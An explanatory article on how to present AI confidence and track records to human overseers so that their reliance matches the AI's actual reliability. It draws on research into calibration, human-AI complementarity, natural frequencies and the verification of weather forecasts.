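# Communicating AI Uncertainty to Human Overseers So That Reliance Tracks Reliability

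## What does it mean for reliance to track reliability?

Many AI systems advise people instead of acting on their own. A program rates a mole in a photograph as probably harmless, and a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. A language model writes a piece of code, and a programmer decides whether to use it. The doctor and the programmer are overseers, people who see an AI's output and decide whether to accept it, check it or override it.

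No AI system is right every time, so an overseer who accepts all of its output passes on all of its mistakes, while one who accepts none of it gets no benefit from the system. Researchers hope for appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's output when that gives the better expected result and overriding it otherwise. One proposal is to show the overseer how often the AI has been right on similar cases, for example "right in 180 of 200 similar cases". Whether this works depends on the statistics behind the number and on how people respond to it.

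### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's output. The two often go together, but not always. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. Someone else may rate a system highly on a questionnaire and then ignore its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that most of them collected ratings of trust, usefulness and the like alongside behavioural data. It concludes that those ratings do not show whether people relied on the AI at the right moments.

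Reliance can go wrong in two ways. Overreliance is accepting output that the overseer should have rejected, as when a programmer uses suggested code that contains a security hole. Underreliance is rejecting output that the overseer should have accepted. Earlier automation researchers, in aviation and elsewhere, called these "misuse" and "disuse".

### Confidence and calibration

An AI's confidence is its stated probability that a particular answer is correct. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are correct. To check this, an evaluator groups many past answers by stated confidence and calculates the share of correct answers in each group. The figures below are invented.

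| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 61 | 61% |
| 70% | 200 | 138 | 69% |
| 80% | 300 | 243 | 81% |
| 90% | 400 | 312 | 78% |

This AI is well calibrated up to 80% and overconfident above it. An overseer who took "90%" at face value would expect 40 mistakes in those 400 answers but get 88. A graph of this comparison is called a reliability diagram.

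*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) explains that if a perfectly calibrated model gives an event a probability of 0.9, the event should occur in roughly nine out of ten similar cases. Calibration therefore depends on which cases count as similar. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes this formal by defining calibration relative to a grouping of cases, which can be coarse or fine. If a single group holds every case, a system that attaches "90%" to all its answers is calibrated as long as it is right nine times in ten overall. If every distinct case is its own group, only an ideal predictor is calibrated. How to choose the groups is an old question in probability, known as the reference class problem.

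Subgroup accuracy lies between those ends. It is the share of correct outputs within a defined kind of case, such as "right in 180 of 200 similar cases." Multicalibration, a stronger property than ordinary calibration, requires confidence to be accurate within many such subgroups at once.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases, 800 ordinary and 200 unusual. It is right in 95% of the ordinary cases and 70% of the unusual ones. The overseer, working alone, is right in 80% of each kind.

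| | Cases | AI right | Overseer alone right | AI on ordinary cases, overseer on unusual ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 760 | 640 | 760 |
| Unusual | 200 | 140 | 160 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 920 |

Always following the AI gives 900 right answers. Following it on ordinary cases only gives 920, more than either party could manage alone. The name for that is complementarity. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give it a definition that fits the table. Divide the cases into regimes, where regime *i* turns up with probability *pᵢ*, and write *aᵢ*, *hᵢ* and *cᵢ* for the error rates of the algorithm, the human and the two together. The team shows complementarity when

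Σ *pᵢcᵢ* < min(Σ *pᵢaᵢ*, Σ *pᵢhᵢ*).

Here the left side is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, and the right side is 0.10, the smaller of 0.10 and 0.20. If the team can't outperform its better member in any regime, the best rule is to use the member with the lower error rate in each regime.

Twenty extra right answers in a thousand is a gain of only two percentage points, although it removes a fifth of the AI's 100 errors. The gain equals the number of unusual cases multiplied by the difference between the overseer's accuracy and the AI's on those cases, 200 × (0.80 − 0.70). An overseer who is right in only 70% of the unusual cases therefore gains nothing by taking them over, and one who is right in 60% would get 20 fewer right answers than the AI. A person who is no better than the AI in any subgroup cannot improve accuracy by overriding it, however good the display is.

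The gain is also easily lost. On average, the team loses 0.15 of a right answer for each ordinary case the overseer wrongly takes over, and 0.10 for each unusual case wrongly left to the AI. An overseer who knows the rule but misapplies it at random in one case out of seven is back at 900 right answers. Donahue and colleagues conclude more generally that complementarity is easier to achieve when error rates vary a lot from one regime to another. In one of their illustrations, the overseer gives the better party three quarters of the weight in each of two regimes, and the team still does slightly worse than the algorithm alone. With the same weights and average errors but a wider spread between the regimes, the team beats both the overseer and the algorithm.

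If this overseer knows only the correct overall figure, that the AI is right in 90% of cases, the sensible response is to follow the AI every time, since the overseer is right in only 80%. That yields 900 correct decisions. A more sceptical overseer might decide that an AI which errs so often needs correcting, and take over 200 cases. Without knowing which 200 to choose, the result is 880 on average. Reaching 920 instead requires knowing how the AI's reliability differs between the two kinds of case, and the overall figure averages that difference away.

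*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) paired people with AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For each 0.1 rise in AUC, the joint accuracy of person and AI was about two percentage points higher relative to the better of the two alone. The AIs' overall accuracy could not explain this difference, since it was the same throughout.

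Complementarity is uncommon in practice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, expressing each as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.23). *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and code studies of generative AI, reports the same pattern across 420 papers. Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI by itself.

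The benefit of pairing a person with an AI depends heavily on which of them is better at the task alone. In the 2024 data, teams on average beat both members when the human was better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments tested this with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. If this hypothesis holds, it is a problem for the overseer in the worked example, who is weaker than the AI overall but has to find the one fifth of cases where that isn't true.

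### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. But it also counts cases where the person would have given the same answer without the AI. Most experimenters therefore use a two-step procedure from research on human advice, in which the participant answers, sees the AI's answer, and answers again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure. It lets the experimenter calculate the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, the experimenter can calculate the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the AI's. Someone who guesses 40, sees 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points between the first guess and the AI's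 estimate, a weight of 0.75.

None of these measures distinguishes good decisions from bad ones. To do that, the experimenter has to compare people's answers with the correct answer and count, among other things, how often people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice. Two scores are commonly used together. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes relative AI reliance as how often people who started out wrong switched to the AI's advice when it was correct. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right kept their answer when the advice was wrong. An overseer who always follows the advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance.

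Scores like these still depend on how each decision turned out, which makes them harsher on people than they should be. If the 1,000 cases described earlier are yes-or-no questions, and the two parties' errors are unrelated within each kind of case, the overseer and the AI disagree on 184 ordinary cases and 76 unusual ones, or 260 in total. An overseer who follows the best rule will accept 32 wrong AI answers on ordinary cases where their own answer was right, and reject 28 right AI answers on unusual cases. In hindsight, the first group counts as overreliance and the second as underreliance, even though nobody who knew only the kind of case could have done better.

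*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a fairer comparison, with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. It defines the level of reliance as the probability that the human follows the AI when the two disagree, because when they agree there is no choice to make. The rational baseline is the best score available to someone who must either always follow the AI or always follow the human, which is 900 in the example. The rational benchmark is the best score available to someone who uses the information about each case. If that information is only the kind of case, the benchmark is 920, so collaboration can add at most 20 correct answers.

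A real overseer can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Or the overseer can follow it at a reasonable rate but in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. To tell these apart they calculate what a rational decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. Applied to four overseers in the example, the method gives this:

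| What the overseer does when the two disagree | Disagreements in which the AI prevails | Right answers | Reliance loss (answers) | Discrimination loss (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 0% | 800 | 120 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 900 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows the AI on ordinary cases only | 71% | 920 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the AI in a random 71% | 71% | 871 | 0 | 49 |

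The overseer in the last row relies on the AI at exactly the ideal rate and does worse than one who always accepts its answer. The same problem occurs in real experiments. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a well-known experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected overreliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that excess lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, on deceptive hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline. The AI was so much better than the participants that they had almost nothing to contribute, and no display could have produced much complementarity.

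Accepting the AI's advice less often overall is therefore not an improvement in itself. In the example, the AI is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements and the overseer in 80, so switching from the AI's answer to the overseer's in 100 of them at random would leave about 38 fewer right answers. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared several roles for an AI adviser and found that a devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

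*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports an experiment in which 210 participants watched recordings of an AI choosing puzzle pieces from verbal instructions and said whether they would let each choice stand. With the AI's ordinary messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong choices and could not tell right from wrong at all. When the messages described the piece precisely and expressed doubt whenever the researchers knew the choice was wrong, participants accepted only 36% of the wrong choices, while acceptance of right ones stayed at 74%. When the expressions of doubt instead followed the model's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors, participants still deferred to them, and their decisions got no better. The improvement depended on the researchers knowing the answers in advance, so it shows what well-placed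 doubt could achieve, not what any current system delivers.

### When a number can help

Across the experiments in their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well human-AI teams performed. A confidence number can help only if it is accurate for the kind of case at hand and the overseer understands it, compares it with their own accuracy, and acts on the result.

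An overall record such as "right in 900 of 1,000 cases" is a poor guide to how reliable the software is on an unusual case. To give a separate figure for unusual cases, someone has to define them as a group and score enough of them to estimate accuracy, and the software has to detect when a new case belongs to that group.

How people understand a stated probability is a psychological question. "140 out of 200" and "70%" are the same quantity, but people may interpret them differently. Researchers have long debated whether counts like this are easier to understand, especially natural frequencies, which also show how common an outcome was to begin with.

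Overseers can easily forget to compare the AI's accuracy with their own, because displays usually describe only the AI. If the AI has been right in 140 of 200 cases of some kind, someone who gets 80% of such cases right has reason to override it, while someone who gets 60% right has reason to accept its answer. Nalisnick and colleagues give a similar rule for software that assigns cases, which should hand a case to the human only if the human is more likely than the model to be right on it. To apply that rule, overseers need a record of their own accuracy on the same kinds of case. Without one, they have to go by feeling. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) illustrates the limits of a display that describes only the AI. Confidence scores led participants to trust the AI more selectively but did not improve their decisions,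 and the researchers suggest that participants may have known too little themselves to make up for the AI's errors.

Acting on the number also takes time. Ibrahim and colleagues say that reliance depends on how accurate people think the AI is, how accurate they think they are, and what they stand to gain or lose. In the worked example, taking over the 200 unusual cases produces 20 more right answers. If each case takes ten minutes, the overseer spends 100 minutes for every error avoided, which is little time to prevent a missed cancer but a lot to prevent a misfiled invoice.

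## Are frequencies easier to understand than percentages?

Psychologists have compared counts such as "180 of 200" with percentages since the 1990s, mostly in word problems about medical tests. There is strong evidence that counts help people combine a base rate (how common something is) with the result of a test or an alarm. There is much less evidence that a single probability is clearer as "9 in 10" than as "90%", which is the claim that matters for an AI's track record. People often sum up the research as "frequencies are easier than percentages", which merges these two claims.

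Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used the term "frequency format" for counts produced by splitting one population into groups and then splitting those groups again. A bare "9 in 10" can also be called a frequency format, but it doesn't have that structure. Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, call the label ambiguous and say that it led to some later misunderstandings. Researchers now call counts with that structure natural frequencies.

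### An alarm worked both ways

Suppose an insurer uses an AI to flag fraudulent claims. The AI flags 90% of the fraudulent claims, which is its sensitivity, and 9% of the honest ones, which is its false alarm rate. Fraudulent claims make up 2% of household claims. The AI flags a household claim, and the overseer wants to know how likely that claim is to be fraudulent.

Working with percentages, the overseer needs Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

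P(fraud | alarm) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.09) = 0.018 / 0.1062 ≈ 0.17

An overseer using natural frequencies imagines 1,000 household claims. Twenty are fraudulent, and the AI flags 18 of them. The other 980 are honest, and the AI flags 88 of those. So of the 106 claims the AI flags, 18 are fraudulent, or 17%.

Both methods give the same answer, but the second needs only one addition and one division. The 18 and the 88 already reflect the base rate because both counts come from the same 1,000 claims. Now suppose fraud is more common among motor claims, at 10%, and the AI is just as good at spotting it.

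| Per 1,000 claims | Household | Motor |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 20 | 100 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 18 | 90 |
| Honest but flagged | 88 | 81 |
| All alarms | 106 | 171 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 17% | 53% |
| Claims the AI classifies correctly | 910 | 909 |

An alarm on a motor claim is about three times as likely to be right as an alarm on a household claim, even though the AI's sensitivity, false alarm rate and overall accuracy are nearly the same for both types of claim.

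People find it very hard to work out from percentages how likely a positive test result is to be correct. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite an earlier report on a mammography problem in which 95 out of 100 physicians gave an answer between 70% and 80%, when the correct answer was 7.8%. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, describe another well-known case. Physicians had to estimate the chance that someone with a positive result has a disease, given that the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The correct answer is about 2%, but only 18% of the physicians gave it, while 45% said 95%.

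### How much natural frequencies help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage ask the reader to imagine an experienced doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a symptom, as did 95 of the 990 healthy people. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only two tallies, the 8 and the 95, to work out that the chance of disease is 8 out of 103, and she can ignore the base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that human minds developed to work with tallies like these. Percentages became common only in the nineteenth century, so someone who fails a problem written in percentages may still be able to solve it in another form.

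To test the idea, they gave 15 problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved every problem in two versions, a week apart. Some versions gave the usual base rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate. Shorter versions gave only the share of people who test positive and the share who test positive and have the disease. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to the nearest percentage point and the student's written working showed a valid method.

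| Information in the problem | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, sensitivity, false alarm rate | 16% | 46% |
| All positives, true positives | 28% | 50% |

The short version requires only a division, and the scorers accepted answers left as fractions. Students still gave many more correct answers with natural frequencies than with probabilities. This is some evidence that counts help even when the problem is simple, although students still had to work out which number to divide by which.

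The wrong answers followed a few patterns. In the household example, the most common mistake would be to answer 1.8%, the share of all claims that are both fraudulent and flagged. Another was to repeat the sensitivity, which would give 90%. A few students subtracted the false alarm rate from the sensitivity, which would give 81%. An overseer who makes the first mistake will ignore nearly every alarm, while one who makes either of the others will believe nearly every alarm.

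Natural frequencies help experts too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of physicians found the right answer when given natural frequencies, and that the format helped in all four diagnostic problems in the experiment.

Later experiments confirmed the advantage but found lower success rates. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, pooled 90 effects from 30 papers and found that natural frequencies improved performance on average. The gain was smaller when the probability and frequency versions of a problem both came with a picture, or both used the short form. Their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, found pooled success rates of 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, as Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. About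 three in four people therefore still got the wrong answer with natural frequencies.

### Why most people still fail

Weber and colleagues suspected that many people turn the counts back into probabilities. They asked 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics, to solve one problem stated in probabilities and one stated in natural frequencies, and to write down their calculations. The students calculated with probabilities in 49% of the natural-frequency problems, but switched to natural frequencies in only 18% of the probability problems.

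In a problem about heroin addiction, 61% of the students who received natural frequencies and kept them got the right answer, compared with 9% of those who converted them to probabilities. Among students who received probabilities, 53% of those who converted them to counts got it right, compared with 13% of those who did not. The format people calculated in mattered most, and the format they were given mattered mainly because it influenced which one they used.

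Students chose for themselves how to calculate, but there is little evidence that the better ones were more likely to choose counts. Those with the strongest mathematical training solved more problems than the rest (50% against 21%), yet used counts about equally often. Weber and colleagues suggest that years of school exercises had trained both groups to use probabilities, or that students did not consider counts quite proper mathematics. The 49% may be higher than usual because this experiment asked for a "proportion", which allowed either format. Most experimenters ask for an answer in the form "___ out of ___", which steers people towards counts.

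Wording also matters. In *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024) ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general population. They rewrote medical screening problems from earlier research so that each number stood next to the group it described. A typical sentence in the original problems says that "12 of every 15 such women" will have a positive result. The researchers also added cues such as "in addition to those 12 women", which hint that the reader should add two numbers.

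Participants given natural frequencies answered correctly between 1% and 4% of the time with the original wording, and between roughly 10% and 28% of the time with the new wording. In the first experiment, natural frequencies did no better than probabilities in the original wording (1.0% versus 3.4% correct, a difference well within chance), and did better only in the new wording. Arithmetic is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since 87% of participants in one experiment solved an arithmetic problem.

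The same first experiment shows why judging a format by how close people's answers come to the truth can be misleading. The typical answer was 53 percentage points off with probabilities and only about one point off with natural frequencies, but most people in the natural-frequency groups had not solved the problem. Many just repeated the base rate of 1%, which happened to be close to the correct answer of 1.9%.

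Attempts to help people by explaining false positives have had mixed results. *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences* (Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage, 2015) describes an experiment in which mentioning a harmless cyst as a cause of false positives raised correct answers from about 25% to about 45%. When Sirota and colleagues added a similar explanation to their diabetes problem, 3.5% of participants got it right, compared with 1.9% without it.

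Natural frequencies may also help by making people's answers depend less on features of the problem such as how high the stakes are and whether the story is about one person or about statistics in general. In their own analysis, Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage pooled 1,773 answers from 500 people to 19 problems and found that such features typically influenced people more when the numbers were probabilities or percentages than when they were natural frequencies. The higher share of correct answers with natural frequencies explained only part of this difference.

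### Why counts help at all

Researchers agree that natural frequencies help but have argued for decades about why. On the ecological account, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage started, people and other animals have always learned about risks by encountering cases one at a time, and the mind handles information best in that form. Some supporters also propose that evolution produced a special mental mechanism for counts. On the nested-sets account, people can reason about groups inside larger groups, and anything that makes those groups easy to see will help them, whether or not it uses frequencies.

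The two accounts also differ on how much mental effort people use. According to Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, the ecological account predicts that people process natural frequencies automatically, while the nested-sets account predicts that they think deliberately and analytically.

Much of the argument is about a format between frequencies and percentages. The psychologists Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez wrote problems about a single patient in terms of "chances", stating, for example, how many chances out of 10 Mary has of showing a symptom. These problems have the same structure as natural frequencies. People did well on them, which seems to favour the nested-sets account. Brase and Hill reply that "3 chances out of 10" is effectively a frequency. They cite a follow-up experiment in which people did better with natural frequencies than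 with chances, and in which those who thought of the chances as frequencies did better than those who read the same text as a probability.

There is a similar dispute about pictures. Brase and Hill report that diagrams of overlapping circles helped much less than arrays of small icons, which people can count. The circles should have helped a lot if seeing the groups is what matters. But *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* found that letting people handle a pack of cards containing the information improved their reasoning with single-event probabilities as well as with natural frequencies, which counts against the view that frequencies are essential.

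Brase and Hill conclude that the ecological account is clearly the better one. Johnson and Tubau prefer to set the evolutionary question aside. They point out that both camps accept that counts without the nested structure are not much better than percentages, which is more useful in practice. In the fraud example, someone could write that 20 of every 1,000 household claims are fraudulent, that the AI flags 900 of every 1,000 fraudulent claims, and that it flags 90 of every 1,000 honest ones. Every number is now a count, but each 1,000 is a different group of claims, so adding 900 and 90 gives nothing meaningful. The reader still has to factor in the base rate, as with percentages.

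In one experiment, Sirota and colleagues tested counts of this kind, which researchers call normalised frequencies. Even with the improved wording, only 4.3% of participants found the right answer, compared with 22.7% of those who received natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also found that describing a group instead of one person made little difference when the numbers stayed in percentages. They gave 15 students 72 problems each, half about the probability for one person ("the probability is 80%") and half about a share of a group ("80% of women"). The students solved 66 of the 540 problems about one person and 60 of the 540 about groups.

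Sirota and colleagues note that people come much closer to Bayes' theorem when they learn probabilities by experience, from cases with feedback, than when they read a summary. An overseer who handles hundreds of flagged claims and finds out each time whether the claim was fraudulent may therefore develop a good sense of which flags to trust. But many overseers never find out, or find out only about the claims they chose to investigate, so they have to depend on a written summary.

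### Numeracy

People differ widely in numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) reports a questionnaire study of 342 college students in which natural frequencies improved performance overall, but mainly among students with high numeracy.

Brase and Hill contrast this with earlier research on other kinds of judgement, where people with low numeracy gained the most from a helpful format. The usual explanation for the earlier result is that numerate people convert between "10%" and "10 out of 100" in their heads, so the format hardly affects them, while less numerate people use the format they are given.

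The difference between the tasks may account for the conflict. Understanding one number takes a single step, and a good format can make that step easier for people who would otherwise struggle. In a Bayesian problem, the reader still has to find the right two groups and add them up. If people with low numeracy fail at that step in either format, an experiment will show no benefit for them. The range of results fits this explanation. Sirota and colleagues cite one experiment in which almost 90% of highly numerate university students solved a short, simply worded problem about red and green apples. They also cite a study of screening for Down's syndrome in which natural frequencies did not help pregnant women, their companions or midwives, and no midwife answered correctly.

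Job titles are therefore a poor guide to who will understand a display. Midwives discuss screening results as part of their work, and the Regensburg students were going to teach mathematics. If overseers have to combine several numbers to judge an alarm, a designer should expect many of them to misjudge it in any format.

### A single probability

Writing a single probability as a count can change how large it seems without making it clearer. Ratio bias is the tendency to judge a chance by the size of the count instead of the proportion. In 1994 the psychologists Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered people a prize for drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans out of 100 to one with 1 out of 10, although the first bowl gave them worse odds.

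A common explanation is denominator neglect, which means giving too little weight to the second number in a frequency such as "20 of 200". Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is nearly twice as high. Similarly, an AI that is wrong in 20 of 200 cases could look worse than one that is wrong in 3 of 20, even though its error rate is lower (10% versus 15%).

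The format affects professionals' decisions too. In 2000 Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient with a history of violence. The share who refused was 21% when the risk of violence appeared as a percentage and 41% when it appeared as a number of similar patients out of every 100. A likely reason is that a count makes people picture violent patients more readily than a percentage does.

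This is a real effect on decisions, but the result alone doesn't show which group decided better. Telling an overseer that the AI was "wrong in 20 of 200 cases" might reduce their reliance on it both when it is right and when it is wrong, which is not an improvement in itself.

The "1 in X" format can also make risks harder to compare. If an AI is wrong in 1 in 8 cases of one kind and 1 in 12 of another, the smaller risk has the larger number, so a hurried reader can easily get the comparison backwards. The format also seems to make risks look bigger. Stefania Pighin and colleagues found in 2011 that people judged a chance of "1 in 200" to be higher than the same chance written as "5 in 1,000".

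The International Patient Decision Aid Standards collaboration, which advises people who write leaflets and websites about treatment choices, recommends using the same denominator throughout and avoiding "1 in X". The first recommendation is harder to follow for an AI's track record than for a leaflet, because the AI may have been right in, say, 180 of 200 cases of one kind and 33 of 40 of another. Converting both to a number out of 100 makes them easy to compare but hides how many cases each is based on.

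Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that absolute frequencies can show the sample size, which a probability does not. This is the best argument for reporting a count. An AI that was right in 9 of 10 cases and one that was right in 180 of 200 both score 90%. But by a standard calculation of the 95% confidence interval, the first record is compatible with a true accuracy from about 60% to 98%, and the second with one from about 85% to 93%. The count has this advantage only if it is the actual tally. If a designer simplifies 180 of 200 to "9 in 10", readers can't tell the two records apart.

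### What carries over to an AI's track record

In the experiments on natural frequencies, people had to calculate a probability from the figures they were given. An overseer who reads "right in 180 of 200 similar cases" has nothing to calculate. In the fraud example, the display's designer can do the calculation once and write "18 of 106 alarms on household claims were right", so the overseer doesn't have to account for the base rate. The share of correct answers in the experiments rose from 4% to 24% because the calculation became easier, which gives no reason to expect a similar gain from replacing "17%" with "18 of 106".

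Doing the calculation for people should help much more than changing the format of the numbers they are given. Even with natural frequencies and improved wording, most members of the public in Sirota and colleagues' experiments could not work out the answer. Showing overseers an AI's sensitivity and false alarm rate, in any format, leaves them with a calculation that most people get wrong.

The count is a finished result only if it covers the right cases. "Similar" cases must have the same kind of AI output as well as the same kind of claim. Suppose the insurer displays "right in 910 of 1,000 household claims". This is true, but an overseer looking at an alarm will probably take it to mean that the alarm is 91% likely to be right, when the real figure is 17%. Most of the 910 correct results are honest claims on which the AI raised no alarm. When it raises no alarm on a household claim, it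 is right in 892 of 894 cases, so the overseer needs one count for alarms and another for claims without an alarm. Even an expert in Bayes' theorem could not work out either count from the overall figure alone.

The displayed figure also stays accurate only if the base rate remains roughly what it was when the cases were counted. If a fraud ring starts to target household insurance and the share of fraudulent claims rises from 2% to 10%, an alarm becomes 53% likely to be right, but the display still shows 18 of 106. An overseer who has heard about the fraud ring and wants to adjust the figure must again solve a Bayesian problem. Natural frequencies could help a good deal here, for instance in a diagram that starts from 1,000 claims and lets the overseer change how many are fraudulent.

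When none of these complications applies, "right in 180 of 200 similar cases" is more informative than a bare "90%" because it includes which cases the figure is about and how many there were. "Right in 90% of 200 similar cases" includes the same information, so to find out whether the count itself helps, an experimenter has to compare how people respond to those two sentences, or something close to them. The evidence has to come from tests with weather forecasts and AI advice, since the medical word problems involved a different task.

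## What does weather forecasting show about publishing probabilities?

*Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports that American government forecasters have published the chance of rain nationwide since 1965. Few other fields have given probabilities to so many people for so long. Each forecast covers a short period, after which anyone can see whether it rained, and people use the number to plan a harvest or a picnic. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018), a paper on how the public understands rain forecasts, cites a national survey in which 96% of American adults used weather forecasts and saw almost four a day on average.

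### How forecasters check their probabilities

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, collected almost 13 million rain forecasts over two years from the National Weather Service and two companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. To check calibration, they compared the forecasts with rainfall records from 734 weather stations. If forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

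Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 22 days in 100, a forecaster who announces "22%" every day is perfectly calibrated but gives nobody a reason to take an umbrella on one day and not another. Forecasters therefore also measure resolution, which is how far the frequency of rain differs between days with different forecasts. Both quantities are part of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. A lower score is better, and it breaks down like this:

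Brier score = variance of the outcomes + miscalibration − resolution

The variance depends only on the weather, and in the town it is 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.172. Skill is a forecaster's percentage improvement over the score of someone who always forecasts the average. The three forecasters below are invented.

| Forecasts over 100 days | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
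| 22% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.172 | 0% |
| 70% on 20 days (14 wet), 10% on 80 days (8 wet) | 0 | 0.058 | 0.114 | 34% |
| 90% on the same 20 days, 0% on the other 80 | 0.016 | 0.058 | 0.130 | 24% |

The overconfident forecaster in the last row sorts the days as well as the one above, and could catch up simply by relabelling the forecasts. Relabelling would not be enough for the forecaster in the first row, or for an AI that attaches "90%" to every answer.

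The real forecasts were fairly accurate at short range. In the cooler half of the year, the National Weather Service's average forecast for the next day was 20.1%, and it rained 21.8% of the time. For three days ahead, the average fell to 16.8%, although it rained just as often. Some of this gap may come from how the agency displayed its forecasts. It did not show 0% and seldom showed 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as zero, as they thought most users would. The Weather Channel's average jumped from 16.6% for seven days ahead to 23.9% for eight days ahead, which can't reflect a change in the weather. An earlier paper, *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008), found that the company's short-range forecasts were accurate between 40% and 90% but not below 30% or above 90%.

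Forecasts can also be accurate overall but wrong for a particular region or season. Bickel and colleagues therefore divided the country into nine climate regions and the year into two seasons. They concluded that pooling the data did not distort their results much, but there were some differences. For example, CustomWeather's next-day forecasts were too low by an average of 3.0 percentage points in the cool season and 6.4 in the warm season.

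### How feedback improves calibration

Human forecasters, as well as computer models, can produce calibrated probabilities. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American forecasting programmes that forecasters could do this for both rain and temperature.

Feedback appears to be part of the reason. *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Onkal and Muradoğlu, 1995) cites two field studies from the 1980s in which weather forecasters improved after receiving calibration feedback, a comparison of their past probabilities with what had happened. With outcome feedback, forecasters learn only whether it rained. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain and then sees a dry day learns very little, because that should happen three times in ten even if 70% was right. To check the 70%,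 the forecaster needs to know how often it rained across many such forecasts.

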